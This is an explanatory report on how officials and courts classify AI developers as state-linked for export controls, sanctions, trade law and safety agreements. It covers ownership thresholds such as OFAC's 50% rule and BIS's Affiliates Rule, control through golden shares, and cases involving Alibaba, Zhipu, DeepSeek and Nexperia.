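# Classifying state-linked AI developers for safety agreements and export controls

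## What it means for an AI developer to be state-linked

A state-linked AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models and has some tie to a government, which may own part of it, control it, fund it, buy from it or use it to carry out public functions. Officials and courts sort developers by these ties when they license exports of advanced chips, challenge subsidies, decide whom a victim can sue and negotiate safety commitments. Export control, sanctions, trade law and the law of state responsibility each have their own test, so a company that is private under one can be state-linked under another.

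Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and in May 2026 it knew of no shareholder with 5% or more. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers and enforces economic sanctions, according to its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). OFAC treats a company as blocked when blocked persons, meaning parties whose property Americans may not deal in, together own 50% or more of it, according to a Commerce Department summary in the Federal Register (2025). Because every known holding in Alibaba is below 5%, the rule would apply only if at least eleven shareholders were blocked. Alibaba also has no known majority state shareholder, so a test based on shareholdings alone would classify it as private.

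The Pentagon reached a different result on June 10, 2026, when it included Alibaba in its new 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds in two sentences. It describes Alibaba as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's stakes in state companies. It also classifies Alibaba as a "military-civil fusion contributor" (a civilian firm that helps the defence industry) because Alibaba is affiliated with MIIT, the ministry for industry and information technology. The notice gives no shareholding for either affiliation.

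Alibaba sued that month. It told the court in its petition that it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC, and that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules. "A regulator is not an affiliate," it wrote (ABC News, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). On October 26 a judge allowed the company to keep lobbyists who also represent Pentagon contractors, but Alibaba stays on the list while the case continues (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026).

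The two classifications do not contradict each other, whoever wins, because they apply different legal tests. Under the original wording of section 1260H, as set out by Lawfare, a company qualified if it was owned by, controlled by or acting on behalf of the Chinese army or another body under the Central Military Commission, or if it was a military-civil fusion contributor. Congress has since widened the section, as DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) paraphrases the military tie as "sufficient connections". The June 2026 entries for Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime and Tencent are all based on affiliation, with no claim that the state owns any of them.

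### The range of ties

A developer's ties to a government can be roughly ranked by how directly they let the government decide what the developer does. The cases below are Chinese, but the ranking would work for any country.

A government laboratory has the strongest tie to the state, which sets its programme and pays for it, with no private shareholders to object. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's AI companies, counts the head of the Beijing Academy of AI among the leaders of the country's state laboratories. In March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, added the academy to its Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports of controlled goods need a licence.

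A company that is majority-owned by the state is a separate legal entity with its own customers and accounts, but the state can normally choose its board. The Pentagon's only stated reason for listing China Telecom, whose entry includes a cloud subsidiary, is that SASAC, China's state-asset agency, directly owns and controls the company.

Minority stakes are harder to interpret. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body, and its founder holds 51.8%. WireScreen traced the ownership of each shareholder and found that, as of August 6, 2026, eighteen government bodies indirectly held a combined 18.1% of the Beijing company. The national pension fund held 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7% and SASAC 1.3%, while thirteen of the eighteen held 0.6% or less. WireScreen calculated these figures itself and sells ownership data, so it has some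 commercial interest in ownership being hard to trace. Even if the figures are correct, 18.1% spread across a pension fund and various provincial and city offices is a weaker tie than 18.1% held by one ministry, unless someone coordinates the holders.

A government can also gain influence from a very small holding if it comes with special rights. A small or special stake that carries a veto or a board seat is usually called a golden share. A national AI fund holds 0.28% of DeepSeek's Hangzhou company, and on the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round, that is the only outside stake with a vote. A 0.28% vote cannot defeat a founder who kept the rest of the votes, but a veto could. Anyone classifying DeepSeek would need to see the shareholder agreement to check whether the fund has a veto or other special rights.

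A military supplier may have no state capital. Its link to the state is a contract, a licence or a joint project, which does not appear in a share register and can end when the work ends. DLA Piper lists military production licences among the facts the Pentagon relied on in June 2026.

The weakest tie is one that every company has, the duty to obey lawful orders from the government where it operates. Alibaba argues in its petition, in effect, that it has no stronger tie than this. If regulation by MIIT were enough to make a company an affiliate, foreign firms with Chinese operations would be affiliates too, which is a good argument against reading "affiliate" that broadly. But this tie is stronger in some countries than in others. Where a government can issue broad orders and courts seldom stop it, it may be able to order a company to do things that another government could secure only by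 buying shares.

One company can have several of these ties, and they are not listed in order of danger. A state telephone company with civilian customers may matter less to a foreign army than a private laboratory with one defence contract. WireScreen calls "private or state-owned?" the wrong question for Chinese start-ups, and proposes asking who has the economic interest, who has the vote, which legal entity the stake is in and who is behind the registered shareholder. Those questions are better, but they don't cover what the company does and for whom.

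### Four families of test, and the lists that record them

Legal tests for a state tie fall into four families.

| Test | What decides the result | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The percentage of the company that certain parties hold | A small holder with a veto |
| Control | Who can decide what the company does, whatever the shareholding | Arrangements that nobody has disclosed |
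| Function | Whether the company exercises governmental authority or serves a military or intelligence end use | A state-owned company with only civilian work, until that work changes |
| Headquarters | The country where the company or its ultimate parent has its head office | Foreign state money in a domestic company |

Ownership tests are the easiest to check, since anyone with the full shareholder register can add up the stakes. OFAC's 50% rule is one such test. In September 2025, BIS copied its threshold for the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own.

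Control tests need more judgement. In the same Federal Register document, BIS warned exporters that it is a red flag if a foreign company shares directors with a listed party or shows "other indicia of control". The exporter then has to investigate further before shipping, but shared directors do not by themselves put the company under the restrictions.

BIS's treatment of Zhipu, another Beijing developer, illustrates a function test. On January 16, 2025, BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List. Its stated reason, in that day's Federal Register (2025), was that they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, with no mention of shareholders. Zhipu said the decision lacked a factual basis, according to Cash's *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. A year later Zhipu went public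 in Hong Kong, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, named state-owned capital from Beijing among its eleven cornerstone investors. The prospectus listed government bodies as holding 4.9% and Tsinghua University a further 3.5%. Those stakes would matter to an ownership test, but they don't affect BIS's reason for listing the company.

Headquarters tests are useful when corporate structures are offshore or changing. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, as is the usual holding company of a Chinese start-up with foreign investors. StepFun, a Shanghai developer, dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, while its rival MiniMax kept a holding company abroad. Officials who classify developers by head office can ignore these differences. But the head office doesn't show how a developer is tied to the state, so the test treats a founder's start-up and a ministry's laboratory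 in the same city alike.

A government list records which entities an agency has already found to meet its test. Using a list saves work, but a listing is of little use without its grounds and date. The 1260H list of June 2026 puts 188 entities under one label, including AVIC, an aircraft maker that SASAC directly owns and controls, and Tencent, which is listed only as "indirectly affiliated" with the army. Legal effects also differ between lists. An Entity List entry brings a licence requirement and, for Zhipu, a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence. A 1260H entry restricts Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, the Pentagon's purchases of the company's products through third parties. China's Ministry of Commerce licenses exports from China and keeps its own lists of foreign companies that it restricts.

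Absence from a list proves even less than inclusion does. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List but the administration held off.

### Why the purpose decides where to draw the line

Export officials want to keep technology from military users, and they usually learn of a mistake after the goods have shipped. This is a reason to define "state-linked" broadly enough to include subsidiaries, new shell companies and civilian firms with military customers. BIS justified the Affiliates Rule similarly, saying that listed companies could set up new firms to receive what they could not buy themselves.

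Trade lawyers care about how public money affects competitors, so a developer's military customers are irrelevant to them. A developer can receive a subsidy even if it is wholly private. It can also give one, for instance by selling computing time below cost, if it counts as a public body, which under World Trade Organization law depends on whether it has governmental authority.

If a developer's system harms someone, classifying the developer as part of the state may make the state responsible for the developer's conduct. It may also defeat the injured person's case, because states and some of their entities have immunity from suit in foreign courts. Lawyers therefore examine the particular act, and may treat a company's work on a government task differently from its ordinary sales.

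Negotiators of a safety commitment want to know whether a government that signs can make the developer comply, and whether the government can overrule a developer that signs. At DeepSeek, the founder's votes matter far more to these questions than the national fund's 0.28% holding, and the government's power to issue orders may matter more than either.

One argument for using the same definition everywhere is that companies could then do the analysis once. BIS made this argument when it adopted OFAC's 50% threshold, since exporters already had to trace owners for sanctions purposes. Sharing the threshold made sense because both agencies want to stop evasion through subsidiaries, but a shared definition is harder to defend when the purposes differ. DLA Piper notes that officials also consult the 1260H list, a Pentagon procurement list, in investment screening, supply-chain reviews and communications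 equipment licensing. An affiliation that was enough to put a company on the list then affects these other decisions, though nobody has asked whether it is enough for them.

### Three errors

Over-inclusion means treating a private developer as a state actor. The company loses contracts and partners, and the government loses a private counterparty that could have made commitments on its own behalf.

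Under-inclusion means treating a state actor as private. This error lets controlled technology reach a government user, or lets a state avoid responsibility for what its own company did.

Officials can also correctly identify a developer as state-linked but name the wrong kind of tie. They then impose conditions that the company can meet without changing what worried them. For example, if officials restricted Zhipu as a state-owned company, the government bodies that hold 4.9% of it could sell their stake. The restriction would lose its basis, and any military research would continue.

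The harm from wrongly classifying a developer as state-linked, or from failing to identify one that is, depends on the purpose of the classification. An exporter that wrongly refuses a sale loses revenue, but it cannot recover chips it sold by mistake. In negotiations over a safety agreement, a broad definition of "state-linked" can do more damage than a narrow one because it may exclude the people who run the laboratory.

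### The order of work

The cheap and checkable tests come first, and an exporter can often stop once the lists are done.

1. Write down the purpose, the exact legal entity and the date. Moonshot's Beijing company and its holding company abroad have different registers, and only the Chinese one is public.
2. Trace shareholdings through every fund and partnership, and apply the ownership thresholds.
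3. Look for control that the shares do not show, such as special votes, board seats and vetoes.
4. Find the head office of the company and of its ultimate parent.
5. Check the government lists, and read the ground for any entry.
6. If subsidies or state trading are at issue, apply the trade-law definitions of a state-owned enterprise and a public body.
7. If someone has suffered harm, work out whether the conduct counts as the state's own act (lawyers call this attribution) and whether immunity bars a suit.
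8. Run the same tests on comparable developers in other countries. If only foreign companies come out as state-linked, the test may be measuring nationality.
9. For a safety commitment, establish who can sign, and in what capacity.
10. Settle how inspectors will check compliance if the parties still disagree about what the developer is.

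## Ownership tests and how to calculate them

Anyone classifying a developer first identifies the legal entity, then adds up the shareholdings in it. The two US rules that matter most are OFAC's 50% rule and the Affiliates Rule, which BIS modelled on it.

Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), both direct and indirect holdings count, and the rule applies even to companies OFAC has never named. OFAC began combining the stakes of different blocked owners in August 2014. Its earlier guidance did not, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014), so two blocked persons could each hold 49% of a company without blocking it.

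The Affiliates Rule also combines the stakes of different owners, but it applies only to foreign companies. It counts only owners that are on BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users, or that are blocked under certain OFAC programmes.

### What counts towards 50%

The rule's text in the Federal Register gives an example in which Company A and Company B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%, for a total of 50%, so C is restricted. If A and B have different licence terms, BIS says the stricter terms apply to C, regardless of which has the larger stake. On that wording, a listed party with 1% could determine the licence terms for a whole company if other listed parties held 49%.

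Company C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too, although neither A nor B owns any of its shares directly. Restrictions cascade in this way because exporters treat a company as restricted once restricted owners hold 50% of it, and then count its stakes in other companies in full.

Restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own, so a company is not restricted just because it owns a listed one. BIS nevertheless advises exporters to be careful with such parent companies.

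Under the Affiliates Rule, exporters count listed owners, not state owners. If a ministry owns 100% of an AI developer and neither is on a relevant list, listed ownership is zero and the rule does not apply. Conversely, a foreign subsidiary that Zhipu half-owned would be restricted because Zhipu is on the Entity List, however little of Zhipu the government holds. Exporters therefore cannot use the calculation to tell whether a developer is state-owned. BIS can still list a state-owned developer by name, as it did with the Beijing Academy of AI.

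### One developer, three shareholdings

Take an invented developer, Larkfield AI, which is incorporated outside the United States and is not on any list.

If two listed owners each hold 25% of Larkfield, the company is restricted because their stakes add up to 50% and the threshold is "50 percent or more". If one of them sold a 0.1% stake in Larkfield to an unlisted buyer, the total would fall to 49.9% and the company would be outside the rule.

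A listed party owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of Larkfield. The holding company is itself restricted because a listed party owns half of it, so its whole 50% stake in Larkfield counts and Larkfield is restricted too. Multiplying the two percentages to get 25% would be incorrect.

If one listed owner holds 49% of Larkfield, the company is outside the rule as long as no other listed or restricted party owns any of the rest. Another 1% held by such a party would bring it under the rule, so the exporter has to check the other shareholders.

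Multiplying percentages down the chain would sometimes give different answers. The table adds a fourth shareholding to show that multiplication is not always the more lenient method.

| Who owns Larkfield | Listed ownership with the cascade | Listed ownership if multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed parties, 25% each | 50%: restricted | 50%: restricted |
| A holding company with 50%, itself half-owned by a listed party | 50%: restricted | 25%: outside |
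| One listed party with 49% | 49%: outside | 49%: outside |
| A listed party with 30% directly, plus 40% of a holding company that has 60% | 30%: outside | 54%: restricted |

In the fourth case, the listed party owns only 40% of the holding company, so the holding company is not restricted and none of its stake in Larkfield counts. Multiplication would add 24% (40% of 60%) to the direct 30%. Excluding that stake follows OFAC's reading of "indirectly", which covers a stake held through another company only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. BIS based its guidelines on OFAC's, so the same reading should apply. TURBOFAC, a research service for sanctions lawyers, calls OFAC's method "extremely idiosyncratic".

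Multiplication gives the listed party's share of the profits, assuming that all shares carry equal rights, while the cascade is a rough guide to whether the listed party could get hold of the goods. Export officials care about access to the goods, because a chip shipped to Larkfield can be passed on whatever the listed party's share of the profits. The cascade becomes less reliable as the ownership chain grows. After four links of 50% each, it still restricts the last company, even though the listed party's share of the profits is 6.25% and an owner with the other half might be able to block a transfer at every link.

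Published figures for indirect ownership therefore need care. For example, an exporter could not apply a 50% test directly to WireScreen's 18.1% figure for government holdings in Moonshot, even if all the government bodies involved were listed. The exporter would need to know the stake at each link in the ownership chain.

### Unknown owners, minority stakes and exclusions

An exporter who knows that a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out what percentage of the customer that owner holds. BIS added this duty to its guidance as Red Flag 29. If the exporter cannot establish the percentage, it must apply for a licence on the terms that apply to the listed owner, unless a licence exception covers the sale. If BIS finds that listed parties hold less than half, it returns the application and notes that the sale needs no licence.

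This duty could affect many AI start-ups, because their holding companies are often in places where share registers are not public. A supplier that learns of one listed investor in such a company, but cannot see the register, would have to apply.

Liability under the rule is strict. An exporter that ships without a licence to a company at least half-owned by listed parties breaks the rule, even if it had no reason to suspect that ownership. The exporter's knowledge affects only the penalty. Checking the customer's name against the US government's combined screening list is not enough, because the list leaves out affiliates that BIS has not named.

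A significant minority stake does not trigger the licence requirement, but BIS treats it as a warning sign. It tells exporters to make sure the goods are not going on to the listed owner, and warns that it may later list the part-owned company too. OFAC gives a similar warning and extends it to companies that a blocked person may control without a majority, for example through special voting rights. OFAC's guidance gives no percentage for "significant", so a cautious compliance department has to set its own threshold.

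Several kinds of company are outside the Affiliates Rule:

- US companies, even if a listed party owns all of them.
- Companies whose owners are on BIS's Unverified List, which is for parties whose use of US goods BIS could not check, or are subject to orders denying them export privileges.
- Companies whose owner merely operates at an address on the Entity List and is not named there itself.
- Foreign affiliates that the government has expressly excluded.

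An affiliate that wants an exclusion must ask the End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can exclude the affiliate by modifying the listed owner's entry if there is no significant risk of goods reaching that owner. A majority can add a company to the list, but modifying an entry requires a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a harmless affiliate under restrictions.

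### Six weeks in force, then suspended

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and BIS suspended it for a year from November 10 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The suspension followed trade talks between the United States and China, as the Chinese business publication Caixin reported in *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025). In the notice, BIS did not mention a trade deal and said it would continue to evaluate the security interests at stake.

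The rule was due to take effect again on November 10, 2026. Days before, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) placed the extension within the trade truce. China's conduct fits that reading, since on November 9 it extended the suspension of its own measures, including export controls on 16 American entities, by two months (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). BIS has still not dealt with the public comments on the rule. The suspension seems to depend on the trade talks and to be weak evidence of whether US officials still think the ownership test is sound.

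In the meantime, exporters use the earlier "legally distinct" standard. An Entity List entry covers the listed company and any branch in the same country that is not a separate legal entity. It doesn't cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS lists the subsidiary too, which is why BIS had to name nine related companies when it listed Zhipu. In BIS's own example, an entry also doesn't normally cover a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia unless the goods are meant for the listed company.

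Larkfield would therefore face no Entity List restrictions today in any of the three cases. The suspension also covers the Red Flag 29 duty. OFAC's 50% rule remains in force, so an exporter must still add up the stakes of blocked persons, and BIS's separate controls on military end uses still apply. Anyone signing a contract for delivery after January 10 should do the Affiliates Rule calculation now, because the rule will return on that date unless BIS extends the suspension again.

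### Nexperia and Wingtech

The main test of the rule so far involves a chipmaker, not an AI developer. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its sole shareholder is Yuching, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), and Yuching is a subsidiary of Wingtech, a Chinese technology company. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List on December 2, 2024 (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia*, 2025). Nexperia was a separate Dutch company, so the listing did not cover it until the Affiliates Rule took effect ten months later.

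The calculation is simple, since Wingtech owns all of Nexperia through Yuching. By June 2025, US officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would remain subject to US controls unless it replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and showed more separation from Wingtech (Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025)). Replacing Zhang would not have changed the shareholding. If the report is right, US officials were prepared to judge Nexperia by who controlled it, even though their own rule would soon make ownership the test.

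The Dutch economics minister intervened on September 30, 2025, the day after the rule took effect, under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the reason was serious governance shortcomings, and the order was not directed at any country. But Nexperia had promised the Dutch state to change its governance because of the US 50% rule and had not kept the promise, Taylor Wessing reports. According to van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025), Zhang had resisted changes that would have shielded the company from the US restrictions.

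In separate proceedings that Nexperia board members had started, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang in October 2025. It also appointed a temporary director and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares still belong to Yuching, which has temporarily lost its majority of votes. The court has taken control away from Wingtech, but listed ownership is still 100%. Under the wording of the Affiliates Rule, Nexperia would therefore be restricted again if the rule returned in January, unless the committee excluded it.

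China imposed an export control on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites but later committed to allowing chip exports to resume as part of its trade deal with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended the Goods Availability Act order on November 19, 2025, nine days after the US suspension began, and called China's steps a show of goodwill (Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)).

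*Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes Nexperia's complaint that the US rule was "too broad and too heavy-handed". A temporary licence covered shipments to the Netherlands until the end of November 2025, and BIS had suspended the rule by then, so the rule never fully affected Nexperia's Dutch operations. The case is good evidence that an ownership rule can put pressure on a company's management, but weak evidence on whether it keeps goods away from a listed parent.

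The US and Dutch suspensions did not end the dispute. The court kept its measures in place and in February 2026 ordered an investigation, after finding that a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and the rest of the group had severely disrupted production. *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a court in Dongguan, in southern China, has since frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets at the request of Wingtech and Yuching. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim.

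On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with total fines capped at €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could explore long-term solutions, and they will now ask investors about a majority or a minority stake (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and become a minority owner of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing a majority sale or trying to split the group. If Wingtech ended up with 49%, and no other listed party held a stake, Nexperia would fall outside the rule but still have a warning sign, like Larkfield in the third case.

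### Thresholds of 20%, 25% and 50% in other US laws

Other US laws on foreign adversaries use different percentages, and they also differ on whose stakes count.

Under the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, a company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if persons based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly. These owners can be entirely private.

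The Energy Department's 2024 guidance on "foreign entities of concern" in battery supply chains sets a 25% threshold, but here the holder must be the government of one of the same four countries. The 25% can be equity, votes or board seats, so the guidance covers some forms of influence that a share count would miss.

The Justice Department's 2025 rule on transfers of Americans' sensitive data uses a 50% ownership threshold, as BIS and OFAC do. But it counts stakes held by a "country of concern" itself, so it applies to a developer wholly owned by a Chinese ministry, whether or not the ministry is on any list.

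Suppose a Chinese government fund owns 26% of a Singapore developer and private investors based in China own 22%. None of them is on a list, and American and Singaporean investors own the rest.

- Under the TikTok law's definition, the relevant stake is 48%, well above 20%.
- Under the Energy Department's guidance, it is the government's 26%, just above 25%.
- Under the Justice Department's rule, it is at most 48%, just below 50%.
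- Under the Affiliates Rule, it is zero.

Lowering the BIS threshold to 20% would not change the last result. Anyone comparing ownership tests should check whose shares count before looking at the percentage.

### The case for and against a fixed percentage

A fixed ownership percentage spares exporters from judging who really runs a foreign company, which a Texas server seller has no good way to find out. It also applies automatically, so BIS does not have to find and name each new affiliate.

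BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 extra licence applications a year. That figure understates the burden because it excludes the work of tracing owners for sales that turn out not to need a licence. BIS acknowledged that tracing owners takes longer than checking names against a list.

The obvious weakness is that a listed company with a 50% stake can sell a small part of it to a friendly buyer, fall below the threshold, and keep almost all of its influence. A lower threshold would make this harder, since the owner would have to give up more, but it would also cover more passive investors. BIS asked for comments on whether 50% was too high.

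BIS can respond to such a sale by listing the company by name, since the rule lets it act below 50%. It can also exclude a harmless company above 50%. The percentage is therefore only a starting point, which answers much of the complaint about arbitrary results, but BIS must again make the judgement about control that a fixed percentage was supposed to avoid. Nexperia learned of the reported conditions for escaping the controls through talks between governments. BIS could treat affiliates more fairly, and keep most of the benefit of a fixed percentage, by publishing the changes in management and voting rights that would earn an exclusion.

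A 50% ownership threshold is a reasonable default for catching subsidiaries of listed companies, because a company that owns half of another can usually influence where the other's goods go. It is a much poorer test of whether an AI developer is state-linked, since the listed owners need not be states.

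## Control without majority ownership

In 2025 the US government acquired one share of US Steel and 9.9% of Intel, but the single share gave it far more formal power. Judged by percentage alone, Intel would wrongly appear to be under more state control than US Steel. Anyone classifying an AI developer therefore has to consider both the state's shareholding and any other means officials have of controlling the company's decisions.

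### Golden shares in the United States and China

In June 2025 President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel on condition that the government received one "class G" preferred share. The government cannot sell the share and earns nothing from it, according to media reports summarised by the law firm Cravath. But The Spokesman-Review reported that, under the deal, US Steel's charter bars the company from nearly a dozen actions without the approval of the president or a designee, including moving the headquarters and cutting the investment that Nippon promised. The government can also appoint one independent director.

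Nippon wanted these powers to lapse after three or four years, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted they be permanent. According to securities filings described by PublicSource, Trump personally holds them while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold them under any other president. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies announced the main rights in a statement, but the law firm Weil notes that the security agreement behind them is not public.

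In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop supplying steel slabs to its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive that the government would use its share to block the move. Counting only formal vetoes would understate the government's influence, because it would miss warnings like this one.

The US government has a large stake in Intel but few rights over the company. It agreed in August 2025 to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, without a board seat or special access to information, according to Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). It also agreed to vote with Intel's board "with limited exceptions", according to a company statement quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The government can therefore seldom use its votes to overrule the board.

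The government seems to have had considerable leverage over Intel before it owned any shares. Of the $8.9 billion it invested, $5.7 billion came from grants it had already awarded but not paid, and the rest came from a programme to make chips for the military. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it largely expected to receive anyway. The government also received a warrant to buy more shares if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, which discourages Intel from selling it.

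China's best-documented golden share is in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which created TikTok and builds the Doubao AI models. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that a firm owned by three state entities took 1% of the subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, in April 2021. One of the three is a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to KrASIA, the firm paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, when the subsidiary raised its registered capital to 200 million yuan. The payment was 1% of the registered capital, which looks more like the price of a board seat than a financial investment. A government official, Wu Shugang, joined the board, the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner*.

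The stake and board seat are good evidence of state influence over the subsidiary, which holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. They are weaker evidence of influence over ByteDance's AI models, because the stake is not in the parent company and one director cannot normally outvote the others. The state's investment also did not win ByteDance every regulator's approval. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) quotes an analyst who said a state-backed investor was not enough to solve the regulatory problems facing the company's planned listing.

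Outsiders have trouble finding such arrangements. Chinese company records do not label golden shares, according to Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data. It suggests looking for a holding of about 1% and for new officers with no earlier connection to the company. In Alibaba's case, it traced a shareholder called Online Investment Suicheng to the internet regulator's fund. These clues also fit ordinary small investors, so they are reasons to ask for the articles of association and shareholder agreement, which would show a veto or a right to appoint directors.

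The question may soon arise for American AI developers. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). A 5% stake on Intel's terms would give the government little formal control of a developer, while a single share on US Steel's terms would give it a great deal.

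### Party committees, state funds and dependence

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. Most large companies in China, including many foreign-owned ones, therefore have a party organisation. A party committee's powers depend on the type of company. In a state-owned enterprise, the party constitution gives it a role in discussing and deciding major issues. In a private company, its task is to guide and supervise compliance with the law and to promote party policy, and it need not have a say in business decisions.

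Having a committee is therefore weak evidence of state control. Better evidence would be a clause in the company's articles that requires the board to consult the committee before making decisions, or a committee secretary who also runs the company. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, 2021) found that listed state-owned firms had adopted such clauses far more often than private ones. It is unusual for a private developer to adopt a strong version, and officials can reasonably ask why it did.

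State venture funds often invest on similar terms to private funds, with rights to receive information, sell their shares back or block certain decisions. A local government fund may also want the company to open an office or a data centre in its city. Officials can look for investors' rights in a prospectus, since Hong Kong's stock exchange generally requires early investors' special rights to end when a company lists. An unlisted developer such as DeepSeek has no prospectus, so officials would need the investment agreement itself.

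A developer can also depend on a government that owns no shares in it. If a ministry provides most of its revenue, or a state data centre provides computing power it could not replace, officials can influence it by threatening to end the arrangement. Accounts, tender records and cloud contracts can show how much business the developer does with the state, but not how easily it could find another customer or supplier, which matters more. A developer that earns 40% of its revenue from a ministry but has private customers waiting may be freer than one that rents all its chips from a city government.

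### What the law counts as control

American and European officials already use several legal tests for control without majority ownership. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign investments in American businesses. The Pentagon and other agencies examine foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before they let a contractor handle classified information. In sanctions law, officials use the tests to decide whether restrictions on a named person also cover a company.

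| Test | What counts as control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses it | The committee can review the deal, and the president can block it |
| FOCI | A foreign interest's power, now or in future, to direct management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work | The company gets no clearance until it limits the influence |
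| UK sanctions | A reasonable expectation that a sanctioned person could, by choice, have the company's affairs run as they wish "in most cases or in significant respects" | The asset freeze covers the company |
| EU sanctions | Any of several criteria, including power to appoint most of the board or to exercise dominant influence | Officials presume control unless evidence rebuts it |

The CFIUS definition names board seats, contracts and "a special share" among the possible means of control. If a foreign government held a golden share like US Steel's in another American company, the committee would almost certainly find control. But its regulations list protections that do not amount to control on their own, such as a minority investor's power to stop the company from selling all its assets or diluting the investor's stake. The same distinction is useful for assessing a state fund's veto.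 A veto that protects the fund's money is ordinary, but a veto over product lines, senior appointments or the handling of proprietary technology is a sign of control.

CFIUS also applies the definition of control to the investor, to find out whether a foreign government controls it. It would do this if a Chinese developer wanted to buy an American start-up.

The FOCI test comes closest to covering dependence. Contractors must report foreign debts and income from foreign customers as well as foreign shareholders and directors. The remedies vary with the strength of the foreign tie. A board resolution may be enough if the foreign investor cannot appoint a director, while a foreign majority owner may have to hand its votes to American proxy holders. Negotiators could adapt this approach for AI developers, for instance by barring state-appointed directors from accessing model weights.

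Gherson's *OFSI updates its guidance on ownership and control* (2024) notes that UK and EU sanctions officials both look beyond shareholdings but use different wording. Practical Law's *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures* (2026) reports that the English Court of Appeal has nevertheless held that Parliament meant the UK rules to continue the EU regime without substantive change. A company that operates in both the UK and the EU should check each test separately.

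### Whether a head of state controls every company

The UK wording has led English judges to consider whether Vladimir Putin, whom the UK has sanctioned, controls every company in Russia. If he does, by the same reasoning a sanctioned leader of any country with a similar system would control that country's AI developers.

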